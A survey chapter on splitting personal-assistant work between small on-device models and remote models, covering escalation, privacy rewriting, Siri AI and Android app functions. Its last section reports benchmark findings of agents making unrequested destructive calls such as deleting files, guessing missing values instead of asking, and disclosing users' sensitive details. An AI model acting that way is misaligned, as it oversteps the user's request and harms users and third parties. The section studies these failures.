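A remote lead model can also direct a local model's reading of a document that the remote model never sees in full. Narayan, Biderman and colleagues tested this in *Minions* (2025) with questions about financial reports, medical records and scientific papers. They first let GPT-4o, the remote model, chat freely with a local model that had the document. The local models struggled with multi-part instructions and long contexts.

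In the improved version, GPT-4o writes a short program that runs on the device, splits the document into chunks, and pairs each chunk with a simple question. For each pair, the local model returns an answer with a citation, or abstains if the chunk isn't relevant. The harness drops the abstentions and sends the rest to GPT-4o, which answers or starts another round. The table gives average accuracy over the three sets of questions. GPT-4o with the full document scored 72.4% on the same sets.

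| Local model | Alone | Free chat with GPT-4o | Small jobs written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 14.0% | 23.6% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3B | 21.3% | 51.8% | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | 44.4% | 63.0% | 70.9% |

The small jobs cost 17% to 22% as much as sending GPT-4o the whole document. As in *Delegent*, a model that performs badly alone becomes useful when a stronger one gives it narrow tasks. Narayan and colleagues did not measure speed, but they calculate that in important cases the system would take at most five times as long as GPT-4o alone. They state that they do not address privacy. The system keeps the full document on the device but sends extracts to the remote model, and in a medical record these may be the most sensitive part.

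### Switching models during a phone task

Jiang and Huang (2025), in *OpenPhone*, describe a phone agent that uses escalation. A 3-billion-parameter model, trained to read screenshots and tap, starts each task. The system works as follows:

1. Before the task starts, the system estimates its difficulty from the local model's past record, and decides when to begin checking progress and how often.
2. At each check, a prompt asks a language model whether the agent is repeating actions, has left the expected path, or is choosing poor actions.
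3. If any of these is true, the remote model takes over for the rest of the task.

On AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 tasks in Android apps, the local model completed 15.2% alone. Pairing it with a remote model gave these results:

| Remote model | Remote model alone | With the local model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.5% | 47.1% |

In a separate analysis with several remote models, the remote model still performed about 65% of the steps, and the arrangement cut remote calls by only about 10%. Jiang and Huang describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, but the two pairs completed 14% and 17% fewer tasks than the remote models alone, which is a large loss for so small a reduction in calls. The pair with Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on 25 extra tasks in Chrome, TikTok, Reddit and Gmail, completing 64% compared with 56% for Gemini alone, a difference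 of two tasks.

The monitor also has instructions to switch when one of three named apps is open. The local model had almost always failed in these apps. A developer can write such a list only for apps that someone has already tested. Jiang and Huang measured the local model's speed on desktop graphics cards, so its speed on a phone is unknown.

After a task switches to the remote model, that model receives a screenshot at every step, including any private text on the screen. The phone agent in the *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) switches only if it has gone off course and no sensitive data is involved. This protects the data, but tasks that involve sensitive data stay with the weaker local model even when it is failing.

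### Escalating one step or a whole request

An agent can also escalate individual steps and then return to the local model. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, compared this with routing on 100 simulated calendar, email, file and search tasks that took about four steps each. The local model was Qwen2.5 1.5B, and the "remote" one was Qwen2.5 7B, which is itself small enough to run on a laptop.

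| Method | Steps given to the larger model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0% | 48% |
| Router, one choice per request | 30% | 57% |
| Escalation of random steps | 30% | 60% |
| Escalation when five sampled calls disagree | 38% | 66% |
| STEPGATE, Younesi's method | 30% | 69% |
| Larger model only | 100% | 82% |

The router seems to have done no better than chance, since sending a random 30% of requests to the larger model would complete about 58% of the tasks (0.3 × 82 + 0.7 × 48). It has to choose before any tool has returned a result, so its choice can't take into account that a search will find three people called Ana. STEPGATE chooses again after every result. Its 12-point lead over the router is unlikely to be due to chance, but its 9-point lead over picking steps at random could be.

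In STEPGATE, the small model proposes a call, and a simple statistical model, the gate, estimates the chance that the call is wrong. The gate bases this estimate on the probabilities the small model assigned to its tokens, whether the call fits the schema, whether repeated samples agree, what has gone wrong so far, and how much harm the tool could do. It executes calls that look safe, rechecks doubtful ones locally, and escalates the rest.

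In a separate test on 52 single calls, using token probabilities alone to pick the wrong call from a pair of one wrong and one right worked 57% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Using all the signals together raised this to 83%. With the full gate, the share of calls that were both wrong and risky, such as sending a mistaken email, fell from 15% (eight calls) to 4% (two calls). These counts are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

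The gate sent the larger model an average of 135 tokens per task, compared with 475 if every call had gone there. It escalated only 31% of the calls, averaging about 437 tokens each, so nearly all of the reduction in exposed text came from making fewer remote calls rather than shorter ones.

Escalation also helps less as the local model improves. A 3-billion-parameter model got 88.5% of the single calls right on its own. With the gate, it got 90.4% right, about the same as with random escalation.

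### Knowing when to ask for help

Escalation works only if something detects the failures. Let p be the small model's accuracy per step and q the larger model's. Suppose the system escalates a share d of the wrong calls and, by mistake, a share a of the right ones. Then:

```
P(step) = p × (1 − a) + q × (p × a + (1 − p) × d)
```

With p = 0.8, q = 0.98 and a = 0.1, a system that catches half of the wrong calls completes a ten-step chain 33% of the time. If it catches 90% of them, it completes the chain 77% of the time, close to the larger model's 82% alone. The formula overestimates the system's completion rate, because steps the small model gets wrong are probably harder than average for the larger model too.

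Small models are poor at making this judgement themselves. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before starting command-line tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, Qwen3.5 9B overestimated its success rate by 38 percentage points, and Tmax-9B, a version trained for such tasks, by 22. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its rate by 13 points. All three were slightly more overconfident on the harder benchmark, where their estimates fell by less than their success rates. A model this overconfident would escalate too few of the tasks where it most needs help.

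Small models are not much better at judging finished work. Suvarna and colleagues had the models pick the attempt most likely to be right from 32 that Qwen3.5 9B made at each task. On the easier benchmark, random picks would succeed 42% of the time and perfect picks 85%. Qwen's picks succeeded 54% of the time and GLM-5.2's 65%. Qwen rated 31 of its 32 attempts at one task as successes, although only one had solved it.

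A larger model can still be overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 100 hard coding tasks. For failed attempts, 62% of the models' estimates put the chance of success at 70% or more.

Better estimates might not be enough either. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models' beliefs about their own accuracy did not predict how readily they escalated. Some were overconfident but cautious, while others slightly underestimated their accuracy and still acted too readily. It is therefore safer for the harness to decide when to escalate, based on observable signs such as a repeated action, an empty search result, or a call that would change something.

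### Removing private details before a remote call

When the device needs remote help, the small model can first rewrite the request. In PAPILLON, a system from 2025, the local model writes a prompt without the private details, the remote model answers it, and the local model combines that answer with the original request. *Privacy-R1* (2025) defines leakage in such a system as the share of the user's identifying details, such as names and addresses, that appear in any remote prompt.

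With Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and prompts tuned for the task, PAPILLON kept answer quality in 85.5% of requests and leaked 7.5% of the details. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026) tested PAPILLON with other local models, before and after automatic prompt tuning. A language model scores quality out of 100.

| Local model | Quality before | Leaked before | Quality after | Leaked after |
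|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27 | 55% | 46 | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 44% | 48 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54 | 29% | 67 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83 | 35% | 80 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 25% | 83 | 36% |

The smallest models lose most of the quality and still leak a third or more of the details. Tuning increased leakage in several models, probably because it rewarded good answers and anonymity but did not directly penalise leaked identifiers.

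Removing every name may not hide the user. The description "pregnant nurse in Austin" contains no name or address, but few people fit it. Li and colleagues also estimate how many people match the details that remain, a measure called k-anonymity. Their estimates come from a language model's knowledge of population statistics and have not been checked against actual figures.

Some tasks need private details. A peanut allergy matters when the user asks for hiking snacks, but not when the user wants help with a script that renames files. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to keep the details a task needs and remove the rest. They compared it with PAPILLON and Presidio, Microsoft's software for detecting and masking identifiers. In the table, a request counts as leaking if the prompt sent to the remote model reveals any sensitive detail the task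 doesn't need. The remote model is GPT-4o and the local one is Qwen2.5 7B, though the Presidio setup uses GPT-4o's answer directly.

| Method | General requests that leak | As good as GPT-4o's answer | Medical questions that leak | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full request sent to GPT-4o | No protection | Reference | No protection | 79.5% |
| Local model only | 0% | 89.9% | 0% | 47.3% |
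| Presidio | 89.6% | 89.2% | 1.8% | 64.2% |
| PAPILLON | 6.9% | 93.5% | 55.0% | 59.0% |
| Trained rewriter | 8.0% | 95.3% | 4.2% | 62.0% |

For general requests, the local model alone was nearly as good, so the best protection may be not to call the remote model. The remote model helped much more with the medical questions, but every protected method scored at least 15 points below GPT-4o with the full text.

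The low leak rates also depend on what counts as a leak. When a language model checked for subtler leaks, including combinations of clues that could identify someone, it found at least one in 68% of the trained model's rewrites and 76% of PAPILLON's. Rewriting can also add private details, as when the trained model invented a pet Chihuahua in a medical question about a child who turned pale.

Placeholders are simpler and work well for values that the remote model only has to copy. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) describes a version in which the device replaces each email address with a numbered label, sends the text, and puts the addresses back into the answer. If the detector finds only 95% of the addresses, the other 5% leak. For calculations, *ReCast* (2026) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues in which the device changes the topic and the numbers, asks the remote model for a program, and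 runs it locally on the real figures. To split the Lisbon bills this way, the device would need to send the rule for sharing costs, but not who paid what.

Screens are harder to protect, because an agent doesn't know in advance which part it will need. In *GoClick* (2026), a small model on the phone finds the button to tap, but the remote planner still receives the screenshots. *CORE* protects more by sending the screen in parts. Ordinary software on the device divides each screen into blocks, and the local model ranks them by relevance. GPT-4o receives the top-ranked block and can request more. On 143 tasks in everyday apps, this reduced the number of sensitive items sent from 969 to 286, while the success rate fell from 74% to 69%. On a harder set of 98 tasks, 589 of 963 sensitive items still left the phone, and the success rate fell from 45% to 38%.

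With filtering, the models also took about 1.5 to 1.7 times as long per task as GPT-4o alone, even with the local model running on a desktop graphics card. A phone would take longer, so faster local inference would make this kind of privacy protection more practical.

Encryption avoids both the delay from filtering and the loss of accuracy from missing details. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a system in which the device encrypts the full request for a secure enclave, a protected part of the server whose contents the operator cannot read. Apple's Private Cloud Compute has a similar aim. The remote model still receives the full request, so the user has to trust the enclave's hardware and code.

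## How the model reaches personal data

Whether the model runs on a phone or in a secure enclave, it can use only the personal data that the harness puts in its prompt, and a phone holds far more data than a prompt can fit. Suppose a user has 20,000 emails averaging 300 tokens each. At 500 tokens per second, a local model would need more than three hours to process them, and the KV cache of a model like Qwen3-4B would take up over 800 gibibytes. The system therefore has to find the few relevant items before the model can use them.

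### From an app's records to the prompt

Phones and computers do this in roughly four steps:

1. Each app exposes records, such as messages and events, and functions, such as one that creates an event.
2. The operating system adds the records to a search index and the functions to a list of available tools. For each record, the index can store the words, the date, the people involved, and a vector that represents the meaning.
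3. When a request arrives, the harness or the model starts a search, which ranks the records and returns the best few.
4. The harness puts short extracts from these into the prompt, and the model answers or makes its next call.

Records can be ranked by vectors in the same way as tool descriptions in tool retrieval. A separate model produces the vectors. According to AndroidDagashi's *448 2026-10-11* (2026), an Android news digest, Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 has 740 million parameters and converts text, images, video and audio into vectors that software can compare with one another on the device. A search for "hotel" could then find a photo of a booking as well as an email about one.

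### A question that needs three sources

Suppose the user asks: "Is the hotel Ana suggested within our budget for the Porto workshop?" The answer depends on a message, a calendar entry and a file:

| Model's call | Extract that enters the prompt |
|---|---|
| `search_messages(person="Ana", about="hotel in Porto")` | Ana Duarte, 2 February: "Hotel Douro is good, €120 a night" |
| `find_events(about="Porto workshop")` | Porto workshop, 9 to 12 March |
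| `search_files(about="Porto workshop budget")` | porto-budget.pdf, page 2: "Hotel: up to €400 per person" |

Three nights at €120 cost €360, so the answer is yes. The model can write all three calls in one pass because none of them needs another's result. But the answer is right only if every search succeeds:

```
P(right answer) = P(message found) × P(event found) × P(file found)
                  × P(model combines them correctly)
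```

If each of these is 90%, the user gets the right answer about 66% of the time.

A search that returns more extracts is more likely to include the right one. Across three searches, five 100-token extracts from each add 1,500 tokens to the prompt, which take 3 seconds to process at 500 tokens per second. Twenty extracts from each take 12 seconds, or 1.2 seconds on a device ten times as fast. A fast model can therefore make up for a less precise search, although the extra extracts give a small model more similar-looking items to confuse.

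### Where the search goes wrong

A search can miss a record because the wording differs. Ana may have written "the Douro has rooms for 120", which mentions neither a hotel nor Porto. Vector search helps with this, but no search can find a message from an app that doesn't share its messages. When a search finds nothing, the model should reply that it found no suggestion from Ana rather than that she made none.

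Data stored on a server is harder to index. In *Spotlight semantic index & entity schemas*, a developer asks Apple whether apps must first copy such data to the device. The developer also asks how soon changes reach the index, how to keep sensitive records or individual fields out of it, and whether it is cleared when someone signs out. The answers affect what an assistant can find, and users can't easily check them.

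An index can also be out of date. Fortune (2026) reports that Apple rebuilt the index behind Spotlight, its search feature, so that it adds content as it is created. That shortens the delay for new items, but even a current index can return an old record. Suppose a colleague later saved `porto-budget-final.pdf`, which lowers the hotel limit to €330. Both files are in the index, and if the older one matches the query better, the model's answer would still be yes even though the correct answer is now no. Preferring the newest match would return the right budget, but it would return the wrong message if Ana has since recommended a hotel for a different trip.

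The model can make an equally convincing mistake when two people share a name. If Ana Lopes once recommended a hotel in Porto at €190 a night for a holiday, the model could multiply by three, get €570 and answer no. Every figure in that answer would come from a real record. The harness can avoid this by finding the event first, identifying Ana Duarte from its guest list, and searching only for messages from her number. The message search then has to wait for the calendar lookup, which adds a pass of about 4 seconds at the slower speeds in the eight-step example. If the guest list contains neither Ana or both, the assistant has to ask which one the user means.

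Answers are easier to check when they include their sources. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, the podcaster podfeet (2026) asked Apple's new Siri about any past donation to an app called Blip. Within a second or two, Siri cited a thank-you email from 23 July 2025 and a reminder to donate, marked as completed four days after the email. The email confirmed the donation. The reminder alone would have been weak evidence, since people also tick off things they have decided not to do.

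### Android's app functions

Apps on Android 16 and later can offer their functions to assistants through AppFunctions. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* compares this interface to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a harness to discover and call tools. Developers choose which features to expose and give each one a description and typed arguments in the code. A library turns these into a file that Android uses to index the functions. An assistant can then read the descriptions, pick a function and run it.

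In one of Google's examples, Lisa has emailed a noodle recipe, and the user wants its ingredients on a shopping list. The assistant calls the mail app's search function, extracts the ingredients from the result, and passes them to a function in the shopping app. Functions return structured results, such as a new task with its ID, or specific errors, such as a missing argument or a record that doesn't exist. These errors are useful to the harness because small models often fail to act on them. According to Google's documentation, an app can also give the caller temporary access to a single item by its address, without exposing all its data.

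Access is much narrower for callers than for the apps that offer functions:

| Caller | What it can call | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent inside an app | That app's own functions | Agent library in alpha |
| Gemini, Google's assistant | Functions of apps registered with Google | Developer preview |
| Another company's assistant | Other apps' functions only with a privileged permission | Android grants it only to authorised system assistants |

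Diaz reported in *'Connected Apps Platform' preview for devs, but users are getting more, too* (2026) that the preview for connecting apps to Gemini opened to developers in October. Until a developer publishes a connected app, only named testers can use it with Gemini, and they can use only the version the developer submitted. Someone who installs an open model on an Android phone therefore can't use AppFunctions to turn that model into a phone-wide assistant.

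### BikeShare, an agent inside one app

In *An on-device agent for BikeShare using the ML Kit GenAI agent API* (2026), O'Reilly adds an agent to an app that shows shared bikes. The agent runs on Gemini Nano through a new part of Google's ML Kit library. Its three functions list bike networks, list the stations in a network, and find stations near a place. O'Reilly limits the agent to eight turns.

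If a user asks which stations in New York have the most free bikes, the chain would run like this:

1. The model calls `listNetworks` and finds the ID `citi-bike-nyc`.
2. It calls `listStations` with that ID, asking for the five stations with the most free bikes.
3. It names the stations and gives the numbers of bikes and free docks.

The function sorts the stations, so the model only has to keep the order, and five results take up far less of the prompt than a whole city's stations would. O'Reilly mostly instructs the model on which tool to call when, and also forbids it to guess coordinates or invent numbers. O'Reilly checked the answers by calling the same functions directly from a computer, but gives no accuracy or speed figures. The data is also public, so the example shows the mechanism without the problems of personal records.

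BikeShare uses the first alpha of the agent library and the thirteenth alpha of the AppFunctions library, so developers can expect details to change.

Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* describes further limits. An app can use the model only while it is on screen. Android returns one error if the app sends too many requests in a short time, and another if it exceeds a longer-term battery quota, which may be daily. An app therefore cannot use this interface to run a chain that sorts a month of receipts in the background, where slow inference would matter least. Speed is more valuable as a result, because a chain effectively has to finish before the user loses patience and leaves the app.

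In return, apps share one copy of Gemini Nano instead of each loading a model of several gigabytes. ML Kit can also produce vectors for an app's own text and images, which developers can combine with Android's AppSearch library to search by meaning. A notes or mail app could use this to find relevant records and add them to the prompt, but only from its own data. Answering the Porto question takes data from three apps, so it requires a system assistant.

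### What Siri AI can reach

Apple (2026) announced its system assistant, Siri AI, in June. Tsai noted in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (2026) that it was still in beta when it reached users with iOS 27 in September. Siri AI has three ways to reach the user's data and apps. Personal context lets it search messages, emails, photos and other records. Screen awareness lets it use what the user is looking at, such as a text about a potluck dinner. App actions let it carry out tasks such as drafting an email or editing and sharing a set of photos.

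Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes Apple's "system orchestrator" as a layer that coordinates data between the search index, the screen and the tools inside apps, although the name suggests a model that plans and delegates. In Apple's June demonstration, a presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri took the schedule from the web, suggested dishes from the two countries, and found a mention of coconut cookies in the presenter's messages. It then drafted an invitation and prepared to send it to a group chat. The demonstration showed a chain of read tools ending in a write tool, but Apple staged it and chose the data.

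Siri can search the contents of other companies' apps only if their developers connect them to Spotlight. The first signs of this appeared in July, when a test version of iOS 27 could read the battery level from some electric car apps, though it failed for one of the people who tried it (Lovejoy, 2026, *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps*). By the September release, Siri could send a WhatsApp message or play a book in Audible. Apple listed drafting an email in Microsoft Outlook and searching notes in Notability as coming soon. A user whose budget is in an app that isn't connected to Spotlight would get no answer to the Porto question, however good the model is.

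### Which steps stay on the device

Apple's servers for these requests, Private Cloud Compute, process data without storing it. Pieced together from Apple's own statements and press reports, the division looks like this:

| Step | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| Searching the Spotlight index | Device |
| Using the App Toolbox, which provides app actions | Device |
| Finding a detail such as a flight code in the user's mail during a call to a business | Device |
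| Expressive voices and improved dictation, on newer hardware | Device |
| Simple requests | Device |
| More complex requests | Private Cloud Compute |
| Agentic tool use and complex reasoning | Private Cloud Compute on NVIDIA processors in Google's data centres |

The flight code example comes from Apple Must's *WWDC 26*, and the general rule that simple requests stay local comes from The Next Web. Apple's announcement does not specify which requests count as simple.

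Data from the index can leave the device even though the index itself stays there. If a server model answers the Porto question, the phone has to send it Ana's message, the workshop dates and the line from the budget. Because the search runs locally, the other 20,000 emails stay on the phone. Users can look at the Apple Intelligence Report afterwards, a log that predates Siri AI and, according to Apple, shows the requests that Private Cloud Compute processed.

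Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the protections for data that does leave the device. The servers keep none of it after a request, and even administrators have no privileged access while the request runs. Devices send data only to server software that Apple has cryptographically signed, and Apple publishes that software so outside researchers can inspect it. The same rules apply in Google's data centres, where Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of the hardware.

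### What Apple's division says about the threshold

Apple makes five models for these features. It names only AFM 3 Cloud Pro, its most capable server model, for agentic tool use, and not AFM 3 Cloud, its standard server model. Scientific American cites a Bloomberg report that Apple's largest model derives from a version of Google's Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters. Apple's on-device models use at most 4 billion at a time.

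The simplest explanation is that Apple doesn't consider its on-device models capable enough for long chains of tool calls across many apps. That would fit the benchmark results, in which small models make single calls well but complete few long conversations. It would also make sense because mistakes can be harmful in a product that reads people's mail.

Apple may have had other reasons, though. Siri AI has to work on the iPhone 15 Pro, which can't run the 20-billion-parameter model, and a server gives every user the same abilities. Long chains on a phone also take time, memory and battery. Apple's announcement gives no scores for tool calls, so it doesn't show how far the local models fall short. The choice is evidence of Apple's judgement about one product in 2026.

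Google's agent library runs the whole loop on Gemini Nano, which seems to imply a lower threshold, but BikeShare's model has an easier job than Siri. It chooses among three functions that one developer wrote to suit it. Siri has to choose among the actions of many apps and work out which Ana the user means, so a model could easily be good enough for BikeShare but not for Siri.

Developers who build on Apple's server models also have to handle requests being refused when a user reaches the daily limit. *Big Apple Intelligence updates* reports this per-user limit and a context window of 32,000 tokens. Once the limit is reached, an app could use the local model for the steps it does reliably and postpone the rest.

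### Files and programs on a desktop

A desktop computer imposes fewer of these limits. With MCP, the harness connects to small programs called servers, each of which offers a group of tools. One might read the files in a folder, another search a mail archive. The connection works as follows:

1. The harness starts the server and asks for its list of tools and their schemas.
2. It adds the schemas to the model's prompt.
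3. When the model writes a call, the harness passes it to the server, which runs it and returns the result.

An MCP server can run on the user's own computer and exchange text with the harness there, although Google's comparison with AppFunctions describes a standard MCP server as relying on the cloud. If the model is also local, the data never has to leave the machine. The user can choose any model, connect it to any program that has a server, and let it work overnight. No company has to approve the combination, and there is no usage quota, only the limits of the computer's speed and memory.

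The user loses what the phone systems provide. A folder server may offer only a search by file name, so the model has to open several files to find the right one. At 500 tokens per second, reading a 10,000-token budget report to find one line takes 20 seconds, while reading a 100-token extract takes a fifth of a second. Someone also has to build the link between the Ana in the mail archive and the Ana in the calendar. Each server adds schemas, which make it harder for a small model to pick the right tool.

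Sparks (2026), in *A Hopeful Word on the New Siri*, liked Siri AI but found that Claude with a set of MCP servers could do far more. Claude is a large remote model, so the comparison shows the value of broad tool access combined with a capable model. A small local model with the same servers would have the same access, but it would still have to pick the right tool and use the results in later steps. Broad access also makes its mistakes more serious, because a server normally has whatever permissions the user gives it.

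### What tests of finished assistants measure

The most extensive public trial of Siri AI comes from the technology writer David Pogue, who gave it 125 requests when it came out. They ranged from "What's my driver's license number?" to "What are people waiting on me for?" In *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (2026), Pogue calls the result "so much better than you think" and says he has largely stopped opening apps. Jason Snell, quoting Pogue in *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (Six Colors, 2026), agreed that it works well, though not perfectly.

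Those two requests differ in how easily the user can spot a mistake. The user can check a driving licence number against the card, but probably wouldn't notice if a list of people waiting for a reply left someone out, because they asked for the list when they couldn't remember who was waiting. A reviewer who scores answers by whether they look right will therefore miss some of the retrieval failures that matter most.

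Other users report problems. One, podfeet, says voice requests on long walks became "very hit or miss" with the new version. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, calls the software really capable but complains that pausing audio takes several seconds. Pausing needs only a single action and no personal data. The delay could come from speech recognition, from deciding where to send the request, or from the model. Pressing the pause button is faster, so the user has no reason to wait for Siri.

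In the September MacStories review, Viticci considers Siri AI's models subpar but finds the product useful because of three advantages that competitors can't match: it is part of the device, it has the user's personal context, and it can act in the apps people already use. In July, Viticci (2026) found in *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy* that Siri AI could carry out several requests from one command, such as setting multiple timers, but did not consider it an agent. In September, Viticci still misses an agent mode for longer work. The praise is therefore mainly for access to data and for short tasks, which is where a small model should also do best.

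All of these tests rate a whole product. When Siri finds a donation email, the credit may belong to the index, the on-device model, a server model, or all three, and the user can't tell which from the answer. Some of Pogue's requests needed no personal data at all, such as one about three old women in Greek mythology who shared an eye. To isolate the small model, a tester would need to know which model handled each request and measure three things separately:

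- how often the search returns the right records
- how often the model answers correctly when it has those records
- how often it answers or acts anyway when they are missing or contradict one another

Simulated personal data makes this possible because the tester knows the correct answer and can change one part at a time. *CAMPHOR* comes close, since its requests require searching a simulated user's data and then acting on it, but it leaves out conflicting records and contacts who share a name. Those are the cases that lead to wrong answers to the Porto question.

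## Wrong actions and needless disclosure without an attacker

A search that returns the wrong record does more harm when the chain ends in a write tool than when the assistant only answers a question. Suppose an assistant makes 20 writes a day, such as messages, calendar changes and file moves, and 1% of them are wrong:

```
wrong writes per day = 20 × 0.01 = 0.2
```

At a 1% error rate, the user gets a wrong write about every five days. That rate is optimistic, given how small models score on single calls.

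### Acting on the wrong object

Suppose a user says: "Delete the old Porto budget and send Ana the new one."

1. The model calls `search_files(about="Porto budget")`. The search returns `porto-budget.pdf`, changed yesterday, and `porto-budget-final.pdf`, changed last week.
2. The model assumes that the file with the later date is the new budget, and calls `delete_file("porto-budget-final.pdf")`.
3. It calls `send_file("porto-budget.pdf", to="Ana Duarte")`.

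The user had only added a note to the old file yesterday. The current budget is now gone, and Ana has the wrong hotel limit. Constrained decoding would not have prevented this, because both files existed and every call fit its schema.

The BFCL would mark this chain as a failure because it compares the final state of its simulated services with the correct one. But extra calls don't affect the score if they leave that state unchanged, such as deleting a file and creating it again. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) rescored BFCL conversations to count destructive calls that the user had not requested. A write counts as destructive if it affects someone else or can't be undone, such as erasing a file, sending a message, making a payment or pressing a car's brake pedal. The open models ran on a server GPU.

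| Model | Passed the BFCL's check | Also made no unrequested destructive call or duplicate write | Unrequested destructive calls in 200 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.0% | 13.5% | 173 |
| xLAM-2 3B | 72.5% | 68.5% | 17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 30 |
| Llama-xLAM-2 8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (remote) | 71.5% | 69.0% | 17 |

The 3-billion-parameter model made no more unrequested destructive calls than Claude, so a small model isn't necessarily more prone to them. But it made 129 such calls in another 200 conversations, where the tool list lacked a needed function for one turn. Models often used a destructive function in place of the missing one. A phone assistant is in the same position whenever an app lacks the function a request needs.

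### Acting on an unclear request

Now suppose the user says: "Move my meeting with Ana to Thursday."

1. The model calls `find_events(person="Ana")`, which returns a budget review with six guests and a lunch.
2. It calls `move_event("Budget review", day="Thursday")`, and the calendar app notifies all six guests.

The user meant the lunch. The search worked, and the model should have asked which meeting to move.

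*AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier test in which agents tended to invent missing arguments instead of asking for them. According to Shahriar and Mastoi, HammerBench and ToolSandbox both include requests with too little information. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, isolate the decision to ask or act more cleanly. They used 223 pairs of BFCL conversations, each pair consisting of a complete version and one with a value or function removed from a single turn, and checked whether the model tried to change anything in that turn.

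| Model | Acted when the request was complete | Held back when something was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 83.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.5% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.8% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (remote) | 83.4% | 78.0% |

Gemma 4 E4B went ahead on almost half of the incomplete requests, even though its default prompt includes an instruction to point out missing parameters. When the seven models tested did not go ahead, 86.5% of their replies requested the missing information or reported the missing function.

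Adding one line to the prompt can help. With an instruction to ask before guessing, Gemma 4 31B refrained from acting on 71% of the incomplete requests and still acted on 95% of the complete ones. Liu and Han did not try this on the smaller models.

BFCL's official score gives no credit for asking questions about missing values, because the benchmark's scripted user never answers them. Telling GPT-5.4 to act without asking raised how often it tried to change something despite a missing value from 11% to 23%. It also raised the model's official score in that category from 31.5% to 45%. A developer who chooses or trains a model by this score may therefore end up with one that guesses missing values instead of asking for them.

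Very small models have trouble abstaining from tool calls. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) reports that a 600-million-parameter model called a tool on 65% of general questions that needed none, and a 1-billion-parameter model on 33%. *HobbyLM* (2026) found a trade-off at 500 million parameters between calling tools reliably and abstaining.

### Telling the truth to the wrong person

In this chain, the user says: "Tell Ana I can't make Thursday's meeting."

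1. The model calls `find_events(day="Thursday")`, which returns the budget review at 14:00 and an oncology appointment at 13:30.
2. It calls `find_contact(name="Ana Duarte")` and gets the right number.
3. It calls `send_message` with the text "Hi Ana, I can't make the budget review because I have an oncology appointment."

The message is true and reaches the right Ana, but it tells a colleague about the user's health. Contextual integrity, a theory from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, explains what went wrong. It holds that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, list the five parameters that define such a norm:

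| Parameter | In the message to Ana |
|---|---|
| Sender | The user, through the assistant |
| Receiver | Ana, a colleague |
| Subject | The user |
| Information type | A medical appointment |
| Transmission principle, the condition under which the information may flow | The user asked only to cancel a meeting |

The same sentence might be fine if the recipient were the user's partner, so a harness can't solve the problem by marking the appointment as secret.

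PrivacyLens, an early test of needless disclosure by agents, checks whether an agent's final action reveals sensitive details from its tool results. Later tests have agents work through simulated apps. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of large models and harnesses on 936 office tasks. Every combination completed at least 93% of the tasks, but they leaked protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of them, depending on the combination. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate and included a sensitive background check.

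The agents leaked credit card details 17% of the time, compared with 85% for personal preferences and 76.5% for booking details. Leak rates were highest for data taken from calendars and data sent to WhatsApp, which is a concern for phone assistants. These rates overstate everyday risk because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something.

What counts as a leak is also debatable. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to check a to-do list and send Nora "a quick message with the remaining". Claude Opus 4.7 sent all 12 items, including the vet and the plumber. Under the test's rules, this is a leak, but the user literally asked for the remaining items. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), pairs of human annotators agreed 78% of the time on whether a response leaked information.

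### Training small models to withhold

A model can learn some of this judgement. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to reason about what suits the setting before they answer. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives the reward for each correctly formatted answer:

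```
reward = share of required keywords included
         − share of restricted keywords included
```

The benefits of training on 590 synthetic examples transferred to PrivacyLens, where the share of Qwen2.5 7B's helpful answers that leaked private information fell from 52% to 34%. Prompting the untrained model to reason about the setting lowered the share only to 46%.

Keywords are a crude measure, since a model can reveal an oncology appointment without using the word "oncology". Tamber and colleagues compared the keyword-based reward with one based on human judgements of example responses. They tested the models on 200 scenarios chosen because current models leak on them. A clean response leaks nothing and includes all the information the task needs.

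| Model | Training | Leaks | Leaves out needed information | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 63% | 49% | 19% |
| Qwen3 4B | Keywords | 45% | 54% | 24% |
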